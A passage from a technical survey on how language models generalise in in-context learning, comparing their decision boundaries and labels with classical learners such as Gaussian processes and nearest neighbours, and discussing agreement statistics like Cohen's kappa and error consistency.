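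When the query was at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell if the examples most similar to it came first. Piskorz and colleagues note that this order should not affect a conventional supervised learner. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides and so have no built-in reason to favour recent text. These models also did worse when the relevant examples were far from the query, but the effect was strongest in the ordinary left-to-right models tested, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Reading from left to right therefore can't be the whole cause. One of the diffusion models, Dream, started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited some of this bias, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

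A grid map's resemblance to a particular classical learner may therefore depend partly on how the researcher ordered the examples. Piskorz and colleagues rearranged the examples for each query, whereas a grid map normally keeps one order throughout. If a model gives extra weight to the last few examples, the same few get that weight at every point on the map, however far they are from it. Putting the nearest examples last for every query would instead make the model behave more like nearest neighbours.

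### Later maps

In *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mapped the decision boundaries of Microsoft's Phi-3 after training it further on 319 public tabular datasets written out as text. Each training prompt contained between 4 and 128 examples, which a retrieval step picked for their closeness to the query.

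On synthetic points, this model still had an irregular boundary, unlike the numerical methods it was compared with. The boundary looked somewhat like that of nearest neighbours, with more uncertain areas where examples were sparse. Wen and colleagues, who judged the maps by eye, describe this as case-by-case generalisation from known examples to unseen regions.

The model's resemblance to nearest neighbours may come partly from its training on prompts full of the query's neighbours. But the model does more than average their labels, since it did clearly better overall on 69 real datasets than a nearest-neighbour method given the same retrieved examples.

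Irregular boundaries also occur outside language models. Wen and colleagues mapped TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, which is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets so that it can make predictions on a new one in a single pass. Its boundaries were generally smooth, but its boundary for noisy circles was close to random when it had only 16 examples.

One possible cause of the irregularity is how language models split numbers into tokens. Llama 2 and Phi-3 split a number into single digits, while Llama 3 takes up to three digits as one token. In Llama 3, 41 and 42 are therefore separate tokens, and the model has to learn from text that they are neighbours. Wen and colleagues suspect that this explains Llama-3-8B's poor results when predicting quantities. Tokenisation can't fully explain the fragmentation, however, because Llama 2 uses single digits and its maps were fragmented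 too.

Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded the features of 11 datasets to one, four or eight decimal places, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed flat. This rounding changes the precision of the inputs, not of the model's weights, so it is unrelated to the 4-bit and 8-bit weights discussed above. The boundary's shape may still have changed, since accuracy alone would not reveal this.

Garnelo and Czarnecki's two-dimensional maps also come closest to repeating the 2024 study on a 2026 model. Their 20 tasks include half-moons, circles and linearly separable classes. Opus 4.6's predictions mostly formed the same broad regions as those of a smooth classical learner, and differed mainly near the boundaries. This is good evidence that predicting from numbers written as text does not inherently cause severe fragmentation.

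The change in querying protocol may still explain part of the difference. The invariance tests have not been run on Opus 4.6, and a model with regular decision boundaries could still change its answers when its examples are reordered or its labels renamed.

### When the features have names

The 2024 prompts contained pairs of numbers without column names. Columns in real tables have names, and a language model receives these along with the values. A classical learner receives only the values, so calling a column "age" or "x1" does not change its predictions.

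Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much variable names affect the predictions of five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models predicted a quantity rather than a class on 20 scientific datasets. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Adding the correct column names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. When Ma and colleagues attached the names to the wrong columns, most of the gain at five examples disappeared, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than no names at all.

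They then built 25 tasks in which the examples could not settle the answer. One uses the bending of a beam, which depends on the width and depth of its cross-section. For a rectangular beam under a given load, the deflection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{width} \times \text{depth}^3}.$$

In every example the two inputs were equal, so the model could distinguish the width from the depth only by their names. The queries had unequal inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the deflection is proportional to 1/8 when the second is the depth and to 1/2 when it is the width, a fourfold difference.

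Ma and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale from +1 (following the original names) to −1 (following the exchanged names). Without informative names, the median score was 0 for every type of formula. With the original names, the medians ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, and exchanging the names made the overall median negative. In 92% of the paired comparisons, the score was higher with the original names than with the exchanged ones.

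This measures inductive bias very directly, because the data allow two answers and changing a word in the prompt changes which one the model gives. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the original and exchanged versions would be the same dataset, so its predictions would be the same.

The examples could override the names, but only gradually. When all five examples followed the exchanged relation, the median score was −0.86 without names and only −0.24 with the original names. With 20 examples, the influence of the names faded towards zero as more of the examples contradicted them. For four of the five models, the pattern fitted Bayesian updating, in which the names supply an initial belief and each example revises it. The names had little effect on the fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the examples have no effect). Gemini 3 Flash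 scored 0.81.

Applying Ma and colleagues' result to classification is an extrapolation, because they did not map any decision boundaries. If the result does carry over, a grid map made from unnamed numbers shows only how a model generalises without information about what the numbers measure. Naming the same two columns "width" and "depth" could move the boundary, and by different amounts in different models. A Gaussian process can also give one input more influence than another by using a separate length scale for each, but someone has to choose those length scales or fit them to the data.

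## Finding the closest classical learner in two dimensions

A grid map can show whether a language model's boundary is smooth or ragged, but many classical learners produce smooth boundaries. Behavioural matching narrows the candidates. Researchers train a set of classical learners on the examples from the model's prompt, use each one to label the same grid, and rank them by agreement, the share of grid points that a learner and the model label alike.

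Garnelo and Czarnecki identified the closest classical learner in August 2026 using their maps of Claude Opus 4.6, which cover 20 tasks, each with 60 examples and 400 grid points.

### The ranking

The library has 252 classifiers because most methods appear in about ten versions with different settings. It contains 21 Gaussian processes, with length scales from 0.01 to 100, and 13 nearest-neighbour classifiers, with $k$ from 1 to 25. The rest include linear models, support vector machines, decision trees, small neural networks, and four dummy classifiers that ignore the query's position. The tasks range from clusters that a straight line can separate to spirals and chequerboards. Of the 20 tasks, 17 have two classes and the rest have three or four.

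Across the 20 tasks, the closest match was a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, which gave the same label as Opus 4.6 at 91.6% of the grid points. The next four closest learners were also Gaussian processes, and 1-nearest-neighbour reached 91.0%. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that Opus 4.6 behaves like a local, distance-based classifier when there are two features, though the match does not hold with more. When they repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen3-235B, the closest matches were different learners, but all were also distance-based.

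The winning Matérn kernel relates the outputs at two points a distance $d$ apart by

$$k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. With $\ell = 1$, the value is 0.79 at half a unit, 0.48 at one unit and 0.03 at three units. A unit here is one standard deviation of the examples, because this learner rescales each coordinate first. If the examples spread evenly over a square, the map is about 3.5 units wide, so nearby examples have a strong influence and those on the far side have almost none. The functions this kernel favours are smooth, but less so than those of the radial basis function.

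The stated length scale of 1 may be only a starting point. According to scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, the library tunes a kernel's settings to the data during fitting, starting from the values the user supplies, unless the user turns the tuning off. The final length scale may therefore differ for each task, so we can't conclude that Opus 4.6 has a length scale of 1. Versions that start from different values can also end up with the same fit, so five Gaussian processes in the top five places may amount to fewer than five separate results.

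### A gap of about two grid points

The difference between 91.6% and 91.0% is 2.4 grid points on a 400-point map. With 60 examples, the area closest to any one example averages 6.7 grid points. When an example's label differs from those around it, 1-nearest-neighbour still gives that label to a patch of roughly this size, whereas a Gaussian process may give the patch the surrounding label. One such example in every three tasks could account for the whole gap.

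The gap would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the two learners agree with each other, but the ranking only compares each learner with the model. The Gaussian process differs from the model at 8.4% of points and 1-nearest-neighbour differs from it at 9.0%, so the two learners could differ from each other at anywhere from 0.6% to 17.4% of points.

Suppose the Gaussian process and 1-nearest-neighbour predict different labels at 10% of the points, or 40 per map. In a two-class task, the model's label must match exactly one of them at each of these points. To produce the reported gap, the model would match the Gaussian process at about 21 of the 40 and 1-nearest-neighbour at about 19, so it would hardly favour either.

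If all 20 tasks had two classes, there would be 800 such points, split 424 to 376. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because neighbouring grid points tend to get the same label and so are not independent.

*Machine Learning Classification of SDSS Transient Survey Images*, an earlier astronomy study from 2014, measured agreement between every pair of its classifiers on telescope images. None of the best methods agreed strongly with one another. If the same were true of the Gaussian process and 1-nearest-neighbour on the two-dimensional maps, many points could be used to tell them apart.

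Choosing the best of 252 scores also favours whichever learner happened to suit these 20 tasks. Researchers could pick the winner on ten tasks and score it on the other ten. The current ranking is decent evidence for distance-based learners as a group, but almost no evidence for choosing the Gaussian process over 1-nearest-neighbour.

### When 91% agreement means little

Two classifiers will often agree by chance if both give most of the map the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

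$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two classifiers kept their label frequencies but were otherwise unrelated. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the expected agreement as

$$p_e = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c k_c k'_c,$$

where $N$ is the number of points, and $k_c$ and $k'_c$ are the numbers of points to which the two classifiers give label $c$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower.

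Suppose a language model and a classical learner each colour 20 of 400 points blue and the rest red, but only two of the blue points are the same. They differ at 36 points, so their agreement is 91.0%. The expected agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{380 \times 380 + 20 \times 20}{400^2} = 90.5\%,$$

which gives a kappa of only 0.05. If each had coloured half the map blue and they still differed at 36 points, kappa would be 0.82.

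| Points each classifier colours blue | Points that differ | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 400 | 36 | 91.0% | 90.5% | 0.05 |
| 200 of 400 | 36 | 91.0% | 50.0% | 0.82 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive way to read these kappa values. If one classifier copied some of its labels from the other and drew the rest at random with the same label frequencies, kappa would be the share it copied. That share would be 5% in the first row and 82% in the second.

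Raw agreement and kappa can rank types of cases differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic judges of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The judges agreed on 56.5% of cases of one type, with a kappa of 0.06, and on only 50.9% of cases of another type, but with a higher kappa of 0.11.

Label frequencies are probably a minor problem for the 2026 maps, because the classes cover similar areas in most of the tasks. If two classes each fill half the map, 91.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.83. In one task, the inner class is a disc in the middle of a cloud of points and probably fills about a fifth of the map. The same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.74 for that task, which is still high.

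### Agreement from being right

Accuracy is a bigger concern, because two learners that are both right at a point agree there, however differently they generalise. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore applied kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, rather than to the answers themselves. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, finds that their raw overlap in right and wrong answers "mostly restates accuracy".

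The small-patch example above also works for errors if each classifier's 20 blue points are the ones it gets wrong. Both classifiers are then 95% accurate and share only two mistakes. In a two-class task, they give the same label whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is again 91.0%, while the kappa for their errors is 0.05. Two learners with almost unrelated mistakes could therefore agree as often as 1-nearest-neighbour did with Opus 4.6.

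Klabunde and colleagues also describe how two learners' error rates limit their agreement. In a two-class task, learners that misclassify 5% and 7% of points must agree on between 88% and 98% of all points. An agreement score of 91% would be near the bottom of that range.

A classical learner can thus rank highly just by being accurate where the model is accurate, so the hardest tasks are the most informative. One of the chequerboards has 16 squares, so 60 examples leave fewer than four per square on average, and learners that rely on nearby examples will make many mistakes. If the model makes the same mistakes as 1-nearest-neighbour there, that is much better evidence of a shared inductive bias than agreement on two well-separated clusters.

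Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared how each learner's accuracy varied across datasets, and Opus 4.6 was again close to the Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour methods. They treat this as weaker evidence than the grid maps, because two learners can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

Adding kappa for errors to their ranking would be useful, but kappa is uninformative if the classical learner makes no mistakes on an easy task. It is then 0 if the model makes any mistakes and undefined if it makes none. Kappa is also imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, the same as the number of points on one of these maps. Averaging over 20 tasks would narrow the interval, but the similarity of neighbouring points would widen it. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier comparisons of vision models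 with people, they still found a general gap between humans and machines, but many of the differences between individual models were not statistically significant.

### How well the model agrees with itself

Even a perfect classical imitation would not reach 100% agreement if the model's own map changes from one run to the next. The limit of $1 - d/2$ for reordered examples applies here too, where $d$ is now the share of points at which two maps made by the same procedure differ.

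If $d$ were 16%, the limit would be 92%, and the Gaussian process would match the model about as well as any fixed learner could. If $d$ were 4%, the limit would be 98%, and the Gaussian process would fail to capture something systematic about the model.

Garnelo and Czarnecki could roughly estimate $d$ by splitting their ten runs into two groups of five, taking a vote in each group, and comparing the two maps. This would probably overstate $d$ somewhat because each map would have fewer votes, though it would miss any effect of the order of the examples.

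*HumanVQA* (2026) shows why such a ceiling is useful. It compared 20 models with people on questions about images, using kappa to measure agreement on which questions were answered correctly. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. When people could take their time, one person's kappa with the others was as high as 0.63, so disagreement among people could not explain the models' low scores. When people saw the image only briefly, it was below 0.4, so a model scoring 0.4 would do as well as a person by that standard.

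Voting can also raise the score. If a Gaussian process always predicts the model's most likely label, and the model writes that label 80% of the time, a single run would agree with the Gaussian process at 80% of points, but a ten-run vote would agree at about 98%. The published 91.6% is for the voted map, so a single run would probably match less closely.

### Counting the points near a boundary

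The Gaussian process and the model differ mainly near the boundaries and in areas where the task is ambiguous. How much we can learn from this depends on how much of the map is near a boundary.

On a 20 by 20 grid, a straight vertical boundary has one column of points on either side, so 40 points (10%) touch it. Four vertical stripes have three boundaries, and 120 points (30%) touch them. On the chequerboard with 16 squares, 204 points (51%) have a neighbour in another square. Randomly scattered disagreements would therefore touch a boundary about half the time on the chequerboard, but only a tenth of the time on the map with one straight line.

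Moving a straight vertical boundary by one grid step changes 20 labels, or 5% of the map, so a disagreement of 8.4% is equivalent to a shift of less than two steps. Any learner that has found the right two regions will put the boundary roughly there. The exact position distinguishes one learner's bias from another's, so the 8.4% of points that differ deserve more attention than the 91.6% that agree.

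The ten votes could help interpret mismatches between the language model and the Gaussian process. A mismatch means little at a point where the votes split six to four, but if all ten votes agree and the Gaussian process predicts the other label, the two generalise differently at that point. Klabunde and colleagues describe measures that compare probabilities instead of labels, which would take the vote split into account.

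### Why the 2024 maps look so different

Zhao and colleagues found fragmented maps for every untuned language model they tested. Two years later, Opus 4.6 matched a smooth classical learner at more than 90% of points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Zhao and colleagues judged their maps by eye and did not score agreement. On their 50 by 50 grid, a map could agree with a smooth learner at 91.6% of points and still differ at 210. If those 210 points were scattered one by one across the plane, the map would look severely fragmented. Opus 4.6 differs from the earlier models in that its mismatches cluster near the boundaries.

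A model that resembles 1-nearest-neighbour need not have a smooth boundary, because the 1-nearest-neighbour boundary is itself jagged on noisy data. Meila (2022) points out in *Prediction Concepts* that the regions of a nearest-neighbour classifier become more stable as $k$ grows. Zhao and colleagues used $k = 5$, so their nearest-neighbour maps look tidier than a 1-nearest-neighbour map would.

The models of 2024 probably did not behave entirely like 1-nearest-neighbour. Apart from slivers thinner than the grid spacing, every patch on a 1-nearest-neighbour map contains an example of its own colour, so any patch without one needs another explanation. The method also labels all its own examples correctly, whereas the areas around Llama-2-7B's red examples turned blue when the researchers stored its weights in 4 bits. Finally, 1-nearest-neighbour ignores the order of the examples, but reordering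 them changed Llama-3-8B's boundary.

Some differences between the two studies can't explain much of the contrast. Zhao and colleagues used 128 examples in their main maps rather than 60, but Llama-2-7B's map stayed fragmented at every number of examples from 8 to 256. Voting removes sampling noise, but the open models' maps had none. Voting could explain part of the contrast with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Zhao and colleagues used generated answers for those two models. The 2026 maps' coarser grid has fewer points where isolated errors can appear, but this doesn't change the expected share of points that are errors.

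Joint labelling is a more plausible explanation, since it might lead a model to apply one rule to the whole list. Opus 4.6 could also write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, enough to work out such a rule before labelling anything, whereas the 2024 models had to give a single label straight away.

The other plausible explanation is the model itself. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than the models of 2024 and may have a stronger bias towards regular regions. Qwen3-235B's results suggest that Opus 4.6 is not the only model that resembles distance-based learners. But Garnelo and Czarnecki tested both models on the same joint-labelling tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the new protocol.

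To decide between them, researchers would have to map the same model both ways. Qwen3-235B is a good choice because its weights are public, so its logits are available. They could give it the same 60 examples and label the grid twice, once by putting 100 points in each prompt and taking a vote, and once by putting a single point in each prompt and comparing logits. The second map would take 400 prompts per task, or 8,000 for all 20 tasks.

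If only the separately queried map is fragmented, the protocol accounts for much of the smoothness. If both maps are smooth, the improvement is more likely to come from the model. Mapping Llama-3-8B both ways would be another test of this, though a model that small may not reliably return 100 labels in the right format.

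## Text classification: nearest neighbours or logistic regression

Researchers can't draw a grid map for film reviews or news stories, because most points between two texts don't correspond to any text. They can still give a language model and a classical learner the same examples and count how often their labels match on new texts. This comparison covers only texts that somebody has written, so it misses the empty regions where a grid map is most informative about inductive bias.

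In *The Alchemy of Thought* (January 2026), Narnoli and Surdeanu used this method to test whether language models behave more like nearest neighbours or logistic regression. Logistic regression represented the theory that transformers run a form of gradient descent internally. Nearest neighbours represented attention, which a transformer uses to give more weight to the parts of its prompt that matter most for the next word.

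### Twenty neighbours for every text

Narnoli and Surdeanu tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six datasets, each with 872 to 1,655 test texts. For every test text, they retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training texts as examples. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. The examples therefore changed with every query, whereas a grid map uses the same set for all queries.

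Retrieval also selects the neighbours for the nearest-neighbour classifier, because the examples in the prompt are the query's nearest neighbours. All of them vote, so the classifier returns the most common label in the prompt. Logistic regression was trained afresh on the same few examples, but with word counts as its features instead of Sentence-BERT embeddings, so the two classifiers differ in their features as well as in how they learn.

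With 20 examples, the accuracies and the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours were as follows.

| Dataset and task | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News Category (10 news topics) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
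| SemEval-2019 (4 sentiment labels) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

On AG News, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours gave the same label to about 90% of the articles. On AuTexTification they had the same accuracy, but their labels matched no more often than they would by chance.

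Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that the language models are slightly closer to nearest neighbours than to logistic regression, but the evidence is weak. They compared the two classifiers on 50 texts per dataset. With 20 examples, GPT-4o-mini's average kappa was 0.53 for nearest neighbours and 0.51 for logistic regression, and Qwen's was 0.47 and 0.44. Llama's was higher for logistic regression (0.61) than for nearest neighbours (0.56). Gaps this small could easily come from the choice of 50 texts or from the different features.

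### Does relevance explain the match?

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to example relevance, meaning how useful a retrieved example is for classifying the query. For an AG News headline about airlines cutting flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, nine of the ten retrieved headlines were about the same cuts and counted as relevant. The tenth was about job losses at American Airlines and did not count as relevant.

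One person rated the relevance of the examples for 50 texts in each dataset, and a second person's ratings of a small subset agreed fairly well (kappa of about 0.7). With 20 examples, the average relevance of a dataset's examples correlated with the agreement, measured by kappa, between GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours on those 50 texts (r = 0.795).

This correlation is based on only six datasets, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.98. It is also the highest that Narnoli and Surdeanu report, with Llama at 0.52 and Qwen at 0.51.

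GPT-4o-mini rated the examples for the full test samples, and its ratings gave a correlation of 0.69. Without AuTexTification, that correlation drops to 0.05, while the one based on human ratings stays at about 0.80. GPT-4o-mini rated 91% of the SST-2 examples and 92% of the AG News examples as relevant, compared with 47% and 70% for the human rater.

Relevance may also matter only because relevant examples tend to have the right label. Across the six datasets, the accuracy of nearest neighbours has a correlation of 0.83 with the 50-text kappas, slightly higher than that of human-rated relevance. The simplest explanation is that nearest neighbours and the language model are both usually right when the neighbours' labels are reliable.

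Relevance also cannot explain differences between models that received the same examples. With a single example from AuTexTification, Llama gave that example's label to all 50 texts, so its kappa with nearest neighbours was 1. The kappas for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen were 0.06 and 0.02.

### Falling back on pretrained knowledge

Narnoli and Surdeanu argue that when the examples are irrelevant, a language model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, while a classical learner has only the examples. The clearest illustration is SST-2, where nearest neighbours and logistic regression each reached 73% with 20 examples, but the three language models reached 92% or 93%. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with one example and 92% with 30.

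A separate experiment supports this reading. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested the same Llama model on SST-2 and found that it was 90.4% accurate without examples. Adding eight randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy to 92.5%, and about 90% of its labels did not change.

But the model still used the examples. When Krishna Kumar reversed all eight labels, accuracy fell to 47.4%, so the model followed the reversed labels about half the time. Examples can matter much more on other tasks. When the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, eight correctly labelled examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%.

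Narnoli and Surdeanu tested the fallback directly by comparing each model's labels with no examples and with ten poor ones. If the model ignores poor examples, the two sets of labels should match. Only 7 of the 18 kappas are above 0.6, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement, although the paper says the vast majority show substantial to near-perfect agreement. On SST-2, kappa was 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.68 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen. On AuTexTification, it was below 0.1 for Llama and Qwen, so poor examples changed their labels a great deal.

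In the same test, GPT-4o-mini labelled AG News articles almost identically with poor examples and with none (kappa 0.86). It may therefore recognise a sports story without examples, and agree with nearest neighbours only because the retrieved stories are also about sport.

A useful control would compare nearest neighbours with the language model when its prompt contains no examples. If kappa on AG News stayed near 0.86, the match would not be evidence of how the model learns from its prompt.

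### Correcting for accuracy

Kappa on the labels does not solve this problem, because two classifiers that are both usually right will still score highly. On AG News at 20 examples, nearest neighbours had an accuracy of 0.88 and GPT-4o-mini 0.89. If their errors were completely independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on

$$0.88 \times 0.89 + 0.12 \times 0.11 = 79.6\%$$

of the articles.

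In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann correct for this with a kappa for errors, which they call error consistency. On AG News, the expected agreement in the kappa formula is the 79.6% above. In one of their experiments, two image networks of different design scored 0.71 with each other but only about 0.07 with people, while people scored 0.33 with one another.

Narnoli and Surdeanu do not report error consistency, but their accuracies and agreement rates are enough to estimate it for four datasets.

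| Dataset, 20 examples | Kappa on labels | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.86 | at least 0.49 |
| SST-2 | 0.46 | about 0.10 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.28 | about 0.79 |
| AuTexTification | −0.02 | about 0.05 |

The AG News figure is a lower bound because the dataset has four labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If GPT-4o-mini labels a sports story "World" and nearest neighbours labels it "Business", error consistency counts this as a match, but the published agreement rate does not.

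GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours are both wrong on at least 6% of the AG News articles, compared with the 1.3% expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracy therefore doesn't explain all of their agreement. Misleading neighbours could cause the shared errors, but so could ambiguous stories and wrong labels in the dataset.

On SST-2, most of the apparent match disappears, with an estimated error consistency of 0.10. The score is low partly because GPT-4o-mini (accuracy 0.92) makes far fewer errors than nearest neighbours (0.73) and so can't share most of theirs. Klein and colleagues warn that unequal accuracies limit how high error consistency can be. For these two accuracies the limit is about 0.38, well above the estimate.

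Error consistency can be misleading on Implicit Prompts, where most of the prompts are offensive. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours each label roughly 95% of the prompts offensive, so they make the same mistakes on the inoffensive ones. Two programs that always answered "offensive" would have an error consistency of 1. A comparison needs both error consistency, which corrects for shared accuracy, and kappa on the labels, which corrects for the shared tendency to answer "offensive".

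### What retrieval puts into the prompt

Retrieving examples by similarity builds nearest-neighbour structure into the prompt before the language model processes it. For 33% of the AG News articles, all 20 retrieved examples had the same label. Almost any learner would predict that label, and GPT-4o-mini's predictions matched those of nearest neighbours on 99.7% of these articles.

Narnoli and Surdeanu point out that the two also agreed on 85% of the articles whose examples had mixed labels, but a prompt with 19 sports stories and one business story counts as mixed. A model that picked the most common label in its prompt would match their nearest-neighbour classifier perfectly without measuring any distances.

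Other experiments suggest that similarity also influences the model beyond deciding which examples it receives. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave older open models prompts that included an exact copy of the query. When the copy had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time and the larger GPT-NeoX 82%. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. When the examples were chosen at random instead, replacing their correct labels with random ones made little difference to GPT-J's accuracy.

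Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, chose examples from the wrong classes, either at random or by taking those most similar to the query. The similar examples reduced the models' ability to tell the classes apart more than the random ones did. Since every example in both conditions had a wrong label, this is good evidence that the models gave more weight to labels attached to similar texts, as a distance-weighted learner would.

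These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and they measured the effect of similar examples on accuracy rather than agreement with a particular classifier. To test whether a language model resembles nearest neighbours on text without retrieval, researchers could give it the same random set of examples for every query. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then have to find the closest examples within the prompt, and the language model would have to do something similar to match it.

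### Eight table rows and a vote

Even with retrieval, researchers can learn more by separating the cases where the neighbours agree from those where they don't. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, October 2026) does this with rows from tables. It compares two Qwen3 and two Gemma3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, against nearest neighbours on 19 datasets. For each query, both methods receive the same eight closest rows.

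The nearest-neighbour classifier weighted each row's vote by the inverse of its distance, so a row twice as far away counted half as much. The language models received the rows' features and labels, ordered from nearest to farthest, but not the distances. The prompt described these rows as the most similar and included an instruction to use them, which itself encourages a model to behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

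With rows retrieved from the whole training set, the vote averaged 85.5% accuracy and the best language model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.3%. That gap is too small to show which is better, but the other three models were behind by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The choice of rows mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues retrieved rows by the similarity of text embeddings instead of feature values, the vote and Gemma3-12B each lost about 16 points.

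The averages hide a difference between easy and contested neighbourhoods:

- With all eight labels the same, the vote and the models had almost identical accuracy.
- With five to seven labels the same, the vote beat every model on average. Qwen3-8B did worst, trailing by 9.9 points when five labels matched.
- With only four labels the same, three of the four models beat the vote, and Gemma3-27B led it by 3.6 points.

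Language models seem to improve on the neighbours' vote most when few neighbours agree. When five to seven agreed, the models overruled correct votes more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Distance also mattered in the most contested neighbourhoods, where no label had more than four of the eight votes. Wang and colleagues divided the queries in each dataset into fifths by their average distance to the eight rows. Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 8.1 points in the closest fifth, and all four models beat it in the middle fifth. In the farthest fifth, all four did worse than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points.

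This last result does not fit well with the idea that models fall back on useful knowledge when their examples are poor. The models did worse than a simple vote when their examples were distant rows with conflicting labels. One likely reason is that models learn a lot in pretraining about whether a review is positive, but much less about how the columns of a particular table predict its labels.

Wang and colleagues also report how often each model was right where the vote was wrong, and the reverse, so error consistency can be calculated. For Gemma3-12B, the median across the 19 datasets is about 0.69, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini on SST-2. On a dataset of credit applicants, the model and the vote were both 73.6% accurate, with an error consistency of 0.75. The lowest error consistency was 0.24, on a diabetes dataset where the model was ten percentage points less accurate than the vote.

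On most of these tables, then, the vote also makes most of the mistakes that the model makes. The eight rows may have led both to the wrong answer, or the queries may have been hard for any learner. Comparing the model's errors with those of a decision tree trained on the whole table would help separate these explanations, because the tree does not depend on those eight rows. If the model shared many more errors with the vote than with an equally accurate tree, the retrieved rows would be the more likely cause.

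## Inferring which functions a model expects

A language model's labels can match those of many different learners across most of a grid, because each label carries little information. Researchers can learn more from each answer by asking the model for numbers instead, then working out which kind of function would make those numbers probable. For example, if the model predicts 0.31 at a point where one Gaussian process predicts 0.30 and another predicts 0.55, that single answer fits the first better.

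### From functions to boundaries

Many classifiers compute a number, such as the weighted sum in logistic regression, and compare it with a threshold. *Bayesian Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) treats Gaussian process classification similarly, as regression on the number that goes into the S-shaped logistic curve. This number is a hidden function $f$ of the input point. The probability of red at a point is the curve's average output over the values of $f$ that remain plausible there. When those values lie symmetrically around their mean, the probability is one half exactly where the mean is zero, so the boundary is where the mean of $f$ crosses zero.

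A function that wiggles a lot crosses zero often, so thresholding it produces many small regions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the crossing rate for the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions. With one input and length scale $\ell$, such a function crosses zero upwards $1/(2\pi\ell)$ times per unit on average. Counting both directions, that is about 1.2 crossings over 29 units when $\ell = 8$ and 9.2 when $\ell = 1$. For the roughest kernel in this section, the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, a function that reaches zero almost certainly does so infinitely often within any distance afterwards, however short, so no grid could resolve the boundary of a classifier made by thresholding it.

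A learner that expects rough functions doesn't have to draw a rough boundary, because its best prediction averages over many functions, which removes most of the wiggles. With one input and the roughest kernel, the mean prediction between two neighbouring examples has the form $Ae^{x/\ell} + Be^{-x/\ell}$, which crosses zero at most once. A patch of red between two neighbouring blue examples would need two crossings. So expecting rough functions can't by itself explain patches that contain no example of their own colour, at least with one input. A learner that drew a random function for each query, instead of averaging, could easily produce such patches.

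### What the kernels assume

According to *The Kernel Cookbook*, the kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's generalisation properties. The squared exponential is the radial basis function from the support vector machine, written with a length scale:

$$k(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

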